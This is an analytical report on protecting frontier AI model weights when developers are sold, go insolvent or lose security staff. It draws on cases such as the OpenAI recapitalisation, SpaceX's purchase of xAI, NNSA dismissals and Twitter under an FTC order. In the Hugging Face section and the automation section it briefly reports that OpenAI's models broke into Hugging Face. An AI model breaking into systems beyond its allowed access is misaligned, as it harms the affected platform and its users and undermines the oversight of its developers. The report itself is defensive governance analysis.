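The two attorneys general agreed not to object on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists California's conditions. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, which would presumably include the weights of its main models. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the corporation, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's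 expense.

This advance notice does not include a veto, but according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general kept the right to go to court if a dispute arises. Twenty-one days is enough to read a contract and question the parties, but it is short for an independent search of a large company's network. The NRC asks for at least 90 days, even for a simple site.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, whose chair cannot be a director of the corporation, may have more practical power over a handover. It can halt a model's release, and the memorandum calls for a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee could therefore require an agreed manifest and a search for intruders before any transfer of weights.

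Robert Weissman of Public Citizen doubts that the nonprofit would use its powers. He called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His objection matters for security because a committee that never refuses anything gives the weights little protection, though it does not settle who has legal control.

Microsoft's rights complicate any future sale of OpenAI. Terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on the day of the recapitalisation give Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights cover model weights and the code used to run them, but the companies treat models meant only for internal use or research separately. Microsoft's rights to research end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has developed artificial general intelligence. Microsoft later announced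 an amendment that keeps the licence for models and products through 2032 but makes it non-exclusive.

A buyer of OpenAI would therefore probably have to leave Microsoft's rights in place and could not demand that every copy outside the company be deleted. The announcements describe legal rights but do not give the number or location of any copies Microsoft holds, and the memorandum does not assign custody of the weights or keys. The companies may have detailed private agreements on both subjects, and they have good reason not to publish the locations.

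### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

Elon Musk ran both the rocket company SpaceX and xAI, which develops the Grok models. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced in a statement signed by Musk that it was acquiring xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion.

Some employees already worked for more than one of Musk's companies. KEYT, a California television station, reported that Christopher Stanley, a principal security engineer at SpaceX since 2018, also held a senior post at the social network X, which xAI owned. Such employees can make a handover safer because they know both organisations, but they can also make the new access list harder to write, since an account created for one company may still work at the other.

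The merger was close to an internal restructuring, but xAI changed considerably afterwards. In March, after a series of staff departures, Musk posted that it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing for its share offering did not mention the post. The group was concerned about xAI's value, but departures also matter for custody if the people who left could read the weights or approve exports.

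MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors about some of the legal risks in its filing, naming the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws. These disclosures cover regulation, price and staff, but they do not show whether xAI's weights moved to SpaceX's systems, who approves access to them or whether anyone took an inventory. They are not evidence that the companies handled any of this badly.

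### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

When a hosting company is sold, the owners of the models it hosts may have no part in the deal. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reported on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, less than two months after OpenAI's models broke into it.

In its announcement, Nvidia gave the price as $12,930,300,000 and said that developers share more than 3 million models on the site. It promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and to let users choose their own chips and cloud providers, and it expects to help improve the platform's reliability and safety. Nvidia did not mention the July breach, private files or customers' access tokens (long passwords for programs). The announcement was a short message to developers, so the omission does not show what Nvidia examined before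 signing.

Most models on Hugging Face are public, so their weights do not need to be kept secret, but they still need to be protected from tampering. An intruder who replaced a popular file could affect every company that later downloaded it, so users should compare the file with a hash that the developer publishes elsewhere.

Private models need more protection. Before a host's sale closes, a developer that stores a private model there should list its files, replace its tokens, remove former employees' access and ask whether investigators found any access to its account during the breach. It should also ask whether the new owner's staff will be able to read private files, especially if that owner develops competing models, as Nvidia does. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the developer can move the weights.

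Existing AI laws help little here. Under New York's definition, a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer, so selling a host does not in itself require a new disclosure statement. Customers need a clause in the hosting contract that requires notice of a sale, a report on known intrusions and time to leave.

### When a developer becomes insolvent

A company with money can sometimes rescue a developer before it fails. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's parent company as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. Suppose instead that nobody rescues a developer in the United States, and it files for bankruptcy with one valuable model and enough cash for a month.

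A trustee or the existing managers will have legal authority over the keys to the weights, but using them may still require approval from two engineers. If both engineers leave, the trustee may own weights that nobody can open. If one keeps an unlisted copy of a key, the trustee may not know that someone else can open the weights. On the first day, the trustee should therefore pay both engineers to stay, appoint a deputy for each and ask an outside security firm to save the logs.

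The trustee should then stop any use of the model that does not earn money for the creditors. Running a large model can be very expensive, but storing it is cheap. The company can keep two encrypted copies in separate places and, once it has records of their contents, delete the rest. This also leaves fewer systems to watch.

As an invented example, suppose custody requires four security staff at $25,000 a month each, plus $20,000 a month for storage, key devices and monitoring. That is $120,000 a month, or $720,000 for a sale that takes six months. The trustee can ask the court to treat this as a necessary cost of preserving the company's assets, which would give it priority over ordinary debts. But a lender with a claim on the company's cash may object, and the staff will not wait months for a ruling. A developer should therefore set this sum aside while it is still solvent, in an account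 reserved for custody.

The trustee should also review the hosting contract in the same week. US bankruptcy law generally prevents a provider from ending a contract only because its customer has gone bankrupt, and a court can often let a buyer take over the contract even if it prohibits transfers. There are exceptions, particularly when the contract includes a licence of the provider's intellectual property. The provider also expects payment for new service, so the trustee should get a written promise from the provider not to delete any weights without notice.

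No AI-specific law in the table bars selling the weights to the highest bidder. Investment review or export controls may exclude some foreign buyers, and existing licences may continue after the sale. Otherwise, a domestic buyer does not need to show that it can protect the model. Courts look for the highest or best offer, so the trustee can recommend a lower bid with better terms, but creditors will want a reason to accept less money.

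Trustees also face a temptation with weights that they do not face with uranium, because they can sell the same weights more than once. Suppose one bidder offers $300 million for sole possession, and three others each offer $120 million for a copy. Selling three copies would raise an extra $60 million but leave three custodians instead of one. The trustee's duty to the creditors favours selling the copies unless the court or a regulator takes security into account.

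The court should approve security conditions before bidding starts. An outside firm can check each bidder's systems against an agreed security level, and losing bidders should never receive the weights. If no qualified bidder appears, the trustee should ask the court for permission to destroy the encryption keys and every listed copy of the weights, which is better than leaving encrypted drives in a data centre that no one is paying. A privacy ombudsman examined the sale of 23andMe's data, and a judge could similarly appoint an expert to report on the proposed custodian of a dangerous model.

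New York's law requires less of a developer as its business shrinks. If a developer and its affiliates earn $600 million in one year and $300 million in the next, then the year after that it no longer counts as a large developer and no longer has to maintain a safety framework or file a disclosure statement. Its weights are still just as useful to a thief, and it has less money to protect them.

### The arguments for and against prior consent

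The best reason to require consent before control passes is that a government cannot reliably reverse a bad transfer of weights. The buyer may keep a copy, and a later fine would not recover it. Requiring consent first would also mean that the review happens while the seller still has its staff, as with the transfer of a nuclear licence.

A consent rule could prevent some failures that current laws leave it to the parties to avoid. A regulator could refuse a buyer that planned to dismiss the security team, or require a search for intruders before closing. It could also set conditions for an insolvent developer, whose creditors may care more about the price than about where the weights go.

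Opponents can fairly object that delay does more harm here than in the sale of a nuclear site, because a model may lose much of its commercial value within several months. Consent also requires officials who understand both computer security and advanced models. A government file of manifests would also attract spies.

Companies might also avoid the rule. A developer could license its weights to another company, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft, or let a competitor hire most of its staff without selling anything. A broad definition of control would catch more of these deals, but it could also require a review whenever a developer signed an ordinary cloud contract. Some people may object to giving a government so much influence over who can own an advanced model, since officials could use security as a pretext to favour a political ally.

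These objections are good reasons to keep the rule narrow, but not to leave every transfer to the parties. Consent should be required only for unreleased models that the developer or a government has found, through testing, to be capable of serious harm. The requirement should also cover a licence that gives the licensee weights it can run without the developer's permission. For other frontier models, notice before the sale would be enough, and New York could require this by making the renewed disclosure statement due 30 days before closing instead of when ownership changes.

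The regulator should have 30 days to approve the transfer, refuse it or set conditions, with one extension if it finds an intrusion. It should inspect the manifest at the developer's office and keep no copy. In an insolvency, the regulator should be able to approve a temporary custodian within a day, so that someone can pay the guards and hold the keys while the court considers the bids.

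## Keeping protection in place when security staff leave

The NRC asks about personnel during a licence transfer, and a buyer may pay important staff to stay until a sale closes. Neither safeguard applies when the people who protect the asset leave without a change of owner.

### Access, knowledge and the authority to refuse

| What the owner loses | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People who hold access | A former employee's account, badge or copied key still works | Remove their access the same day and replace the keys they knew |
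| People who know where things are and why | An alarm fails and nobody can repair it, or someone removes a precaution because it looks pointless | Written procedures that other staff have rehearsed |
| People with the authority to refuse an unsafe order | An executive asks for something dangerous and everyone left complies | A named deputy with independent authority to stop work |

The same senior engineer may hold a master key, remember why one backup is kept offline, and be the only employee willing to say no to the chief executive. Closing that engineer's account deals with the key, but the organisation still loses the engineer's knowledge and willingness to object.

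The employer should remove access at the moment it tells someone they are leaving. It should disable accounts rather than delete them, because deletion can destroy logs and stop automatic jobs that run under the person's name. Shared passwords and keys take longer, since the employer must replace each one the person could have read. The employer also needs a personal phone number for every leaver, in case it has a question the next day.

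A written procedure is reliable only if someone unfamiliar with the job has followed it. Twice a year, a colleague who has never replaced a key or restarted the alarm recorder should do so from the instructions while the expert watches in silence. Wherever the colleague gets stuck, the expert adds the missing step and the reason for it.

The deputy should report to the board rather than the executive whose orders they may have to refuse, and only the board should be able to dismiss the deputy. The deputy should be able to stop an export of data or material but not order one. A veto can be misused, so a stop could expire after 72 hours unless the board extends it.

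### The dismissals at the US nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the US nuclear weapons stockpile and works to keep weapons material away from terrorists. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing the NNSA's probationary employees. Most were recent recruits, but some were long-serving staff on probation after a promotion.

NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025) describes a hurried process in which managers had 200 characters to explain why each job mattered. On 13 February they learned that the administration had refused most of the exemptions they wanted. Some employees received a termination letter late at night and lost their work email minutes later. Others heard from a manager that they had been fired and never received a letter. By the next day, many did not know whether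 they still had a job. Two still had their work laptops, although these held no classified information.

Some of the probationary staff checked emergency plans at weapons sites, and others worked to stop terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many of the probationary staff held the Energy Department's highest security clearance.

The agency's acting head withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals late on 14 February, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Hill's *Trump administration reverses nuclear agency firings* reports that the agency often had no personal contact details for the staff it wanted back, which made them harder to reach.

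Accounts of how many people lost their jobs differ widely. The Energy Department said fewer than 50, mainly administrative and clerical staff. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who put the number between 300 and 400. A week after the dismissals, NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that it had issued 177 notices and withdrawn all but 27, and that the other 150 employees had returned to work.

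The department may have counted only the dismissals that stood. People who never received a letter could explain part of the gap between 177 and the higher estimates, but perhaps not all of it, because The Hill reports that the letter withdrawing the dismissals went to more than 300 people.

Most of the last 27 worked in budgets, personnel, communications or programme analysis, but they included an engineer and a programme manager at the office that oversees Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The agency judged that the 27 jobs had little or no immediate effect on national security or public safety. In March a federal judge held that dismissals of probationary staff across the government were unlawful. *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period* (Trznadel, 2025) then withdrew the Energy Department's February notices. The memo probably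 covered the remaining 27, though it is addressed only to "All Impacted Employees".

The agency probably lost more people to resignations than to dismissals. By 20 February, 153 employees had asked to join a government programme that paid staff for several months if they agreed to leave, and USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that more than 130 left that way. NNSA had excluded 503 people from the offer, including 374 federal agents in its secure transport office. For everyone else, it could refuse a request only by exempting that whole type of job. An owner that offers voluntary redundancy should therefore decide which posts it cannot lose before it opens the offer.

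The effect on security is less clear. The agency called the reductions "manageable". Marvin Adams, who ran its weapons programmes until January 2025, worried mainly about late deliveries of warheads. None of these accounts describes a theft or a break-in, but a loss of expertise may take years to cause a visible failure.

In April 2026 the agency's head told lawmakers that he planned to hire about 100 federal employees, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Williams* (2026). New staff may lack the knowledge of those who left. Another part of the Energy Department, the office that cleans up old nuclear sites, lost 409 people in the 2025 financial year, 180 of them from jobs it considered critical. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that new recruits at the office's Hanford site in Washington state struggled to make up for lost institutional knowledge, as Exchange Monitor also reports.

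### The furlough of October 2025

Eight months after the dismissals, on 18 October, NNSA ran out of money for federal salaries because Congress had not agreed on a budget. Two days later it furloughed about 1,400 employees, most of its staff. *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open* (Salem, 2025) reports that 375 stayed at work.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that emergency employees remained and the stockpile was safe. Daly (2025), in *Latest federal workers to get furloughed*, quotes senior Republicans and a Democrat who disagreed with the furlough. The Department of Energy (2025) announced on 13 November that normal operations had resumed, so the furlough lasted about three and a half weeks.

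Wright's claim is plausible as far as the guards are concerned. Contractors run the weapons plants and laboratories and employ the guards there, and they kept working. E&E News' *Nuclear security chief warns Johnson of shutdown impacts* reports that the agency had warned it might have to suspend some other work, including programmes to extend the life of warheads and stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

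NNSA's facility representatives watch contractors' work in person to make sure it is safe. Six of the agency's seven field offices eventually kept some of these representatives on duty. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), an independent government body, found that their remaining duties did not always match the work the contractors were doing. Some contractors continued significant work with little day-to-day federal oversight.

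The board was writing about accidents, though its letter does not describe one, and its advice applies to security too. An owner that sends home the person who can stop a job should also pause the job. The simplest way to prepare is to list, for each protective post, the work that must stop when that post is empty.

### Twitter under a federal order

Twitter remained bound by a federal order after it was sold, and the damage came from departures after the sale. In May 2022 the company had settled claims that it misled users about how it used their phone numbers and email addresses. It paid $150 million and accepted an FTC order that required a privacy and security programme, limits on access to user data and regular outside assessments. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October.

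On 4 November Twitter cut about half of its workforce. Within days its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned. They had been the last three members of the committee that decided how the company should handle data under the order.

The Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) quotes testimony from two former Twitter executives (Twitter became X Corp. in 2023). Lea Kissner, the former security chief, said that about half of the company's information security controls no longer had a person responsible for them. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, said the same of about 37 per cent of privacy controls. A control without an owner may keep working for months, but nobody is responsible for noticing when it stops.

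Musk told employees that he was solely responsible and that they should report security incidents directly to him. This made clear who was in charge, but it also meant that the person giving the riskiest orders would judge whether they were safe.

In early December, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter". The company assigned the journalist a laptop and an account, and intended to give the account more privileges than an ordinary employee has. Long-serving security employees intervened, and employees used the systems on the journalist's behalf instead. The FTC (2024) concluded that following the original instruction would have violated its order, and dropped its questions on the subject once it learned that staff had prevented direct access.

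Other safeguards failed. Also in December, Musk ordered servers moved to another data centre within days or weeks. Company policy required staff to wipe servers before moving them out of a building, but there was no time to arrange this, so the servers were moved with their data still on them. A former director of threat management also described a text message in which Musk demanded immediate access for an assistant and threatened to fire anyone who stood in the way. Whether an unsafe order was carried out seems to have depended on which staff were still there and how much they were willing to risk.

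The departures also made the company difficult to inspect. Ernst & Young was hired to assess the security programme, but its main contact changed six times in two months. The firm resigned in February 2023 without producing a report, and the company found another assessor.

Most of this evidence is testimony from former employees, selected by government lawyers who were opposing X Corp.'s attempt to end the order. The company accused the FTC of bias and of interfering with the assessment. An Ernst & Young partner testified that FTC staff seemed to expect the assessment to find problems, but he said his firm left because of the shortage of time and staff and the turnover among executives. The testimony is good evidence that controls were left with no one responsible for them, but it does not prove that anyone stole user data as a result.

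The company's attempt failed in court. X Corp. then submitted a *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* to the FTC, which had a new chairman, asking it to cancel the order or end it in December 2026. The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition that June. The company argues that everyone responsible for the old failures has left and that it has since built a world-class programme. The departures alone are weak support for its case, because the people who leave after a failure often include those who know how to prevent the next one. A recent independent assessment would be much better evidence.

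### Security staff and safety researchers at AI developers

News reports about people leaving an AI company's "safety team" often treat two jobs as one. Security staff keep thieves and unauthorised employees away from the weights and run the key devices, approvals and alarms. Safety researchers study how a model behaves and whether its developer can control it.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. That may have made future models less safe, but it did not in itself make the existing weights easier to steal. A developer could also lose every engineer who understands the devices that hold its encryption keys and still publish as much safety research as before.

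Safety research and security work overlap in places. Many safety researchers can read the weights, so when they leave, the company has to close their accounts as quickly as anyone else's. A researcher may also be the person most likely to object to a reckless release. The effect of departures on custody depends on whether the people who left could open the weights, ran the alarms or could block an export, so the departures at xAI in early 2026 could have affected custody a great deal or hardly at all.

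In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security, reliability and privacy work. Because that total covers all three kinds of work, it doesn't show how many of them protect model weights. Product engineers have the advantage of already knowing the company's software, but they still have to learn which precautions matter and why. Giving them all access on the first day would give a thief up to 150 more accounts to target.

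Published company policies are often vague about who can refuse an unsafe order. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated risk officer in detail, and the median score for this practice was zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may have a powerful security chief whom its policy never mentions, or may describe the post well and leave it vacant.

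A minimum for security staffing would fit well into outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. It also proposes periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident. Staffing can change suddenly, even though it normally looks slow-moving. Twitter, for example, lost half of its workforce in one round of layoffs. Auditors should therefore list the minimum number of security staff as an assumption, and the developer should have to report within a day if staffing falls below it.

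### When a team of eight loses five

Suppose a developer has eight security staff, three of whom are approvers. Two approvers must agree before anyone can export the weights or change a master key. On Monday, five of the eight staff leave, including two approvers.

Until someone disables the departed approvers' accounts, two people who no longer work for the company can approve an export together. Once the company disables those accounts, only one approver is left. Each approval takes two people, so nobody can approve anything, including the replacement of the keys that the leavers knew. The company needs a recovery approver outside the security team, such as an external firm that keeps its credential sealed until an emergency.

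The alarm watch also fails on the first day. A week has 168 hours, and one person covers about 34 of them after holidays, illness and training, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes five people. The three who remain can cover 102 hours, or 61 per cent of the week, if they do nothing else.

| Control | On the first day | If nobody replaces the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Leavers can misuse it until the company disables their accounts, then it blocks everyone | Managers may be tempted to let one person approve |
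| Alarm watch | Unstaffed for 66 hours a week | Tired staff start to miss alarms in the other hours too |
| Encryption of stored weights | Works | Leavers still know any old keys that the company has not replaced |
| Access logs | Work | Nobody connects new servers to the logging system |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Works | Temporary exceptions become permanent |
| Software updates | Up to date | Attackers learn of flaws that nobody has repaired |
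| Weight manifest | Accurate | Wrong as soon as someone saves an unlisted checkpoint |

The controls that decay are easier to overlook because a dashboard may show them all working for weeks. The three remaining employees should therefore deal with the approvals and the watch first, then give every other control a temporary owner and a date for its next check.

A reasonable staffing floor for this company is five trained security staff, including two approvers from different teams, and a deputy with the authority to stop work. If staffing falls below this floor, the company suspends access to the weights. The floor is five because of the alarm watch, so a company that pays an outside firm to answer alarms at night could set it lower. Five people would have little time for repairs, so the company should start recruiting urgently when it is down to six.

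Two approvers are a minimum for emergencies. If each is unavailable one day in five, independently of the other, both are available only 64 per cent of the time. With three approvers, at least two are available about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers who often have to wait for approval will look for ways around it.

The company can suspend access without shutting down the service immediately. It stops exports, new stored copies and researchers' direct access to the weights. Servers already running the model can continue for up to 72 hours if someone watches the alarms at all times. If the company still has too few staff after that, it shuts down the servers and leaves the stored weights encrypted. With three people left, the company in the example would need outside help watching the alarms on the same day.

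Executives will be reluctant to stop a service that earns money, so the staffing floor should take effect automatically. The key device can enforce part of it by prompting each approver every week to confirm that they are still in post, and blocking exports if fewer than two do. The deputy can count the rest of the team. Only people who have rehearsed their procedures in the past six months should count toward the floor, because otherwise the company could meet it by giving five untrained employees new job titles.

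A minimum staffing level gives security staff more bargaining power, since a few resignations could halt valuable work. But the company can reduce that power by training people in other departments to fill in before it needs them. Ignoring a staff shortage would not make the company any safer.

### Whether automation can replace the missing people

Automation can do some of this work better than people. Software can close a leaver's accounts on hundreds of systems in seconds, and it can read logs all night without getting tired. If a company receives 200 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, staff need about 33 hours to check one day's alerts. Software that correctly handles 95 per cent would leave them ten alerts, or 100 minutes of work.

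One of those ten may still arrive at three in the morning, so automation reduces the amount of work much more than the number of hours someone has to be reachable. It might let the company replace a staffed watch with fewer people on call at home, if the software can cut off access while they wake up.

Automated controls also need someone to maintain them. A program that closes accounts covers only the systems on its list, so somebody has to add new ones. If a developer uses its own AI model to protect that model's weights, one fault could affect both the protection and the weights. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer should at least have a different system and a person check the model's work.

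Refusing an order is the part of a security employee's job that software replaces least well. Software can block an export, but only until someone with an administrator's password changes the rule, and an executive who can fire anyone who refuses can usually get it changed. Requiring approval from an outside party makes this harder, but the protection then depends on a person again.

A developer that believes software can replace five of its eight security staff can test this before dismissing them. It can send the five on leave for two weeks, with their access suspended, and keep them on call for a real emergency. Meanwhile, outside testers try to steal a decoy file at night, let a security certificate expire and send the remaining staff an order they should refuse. If the three remaining staff and the software handle all of this, the developer has a good case for lowering its minimum number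 of security staff.
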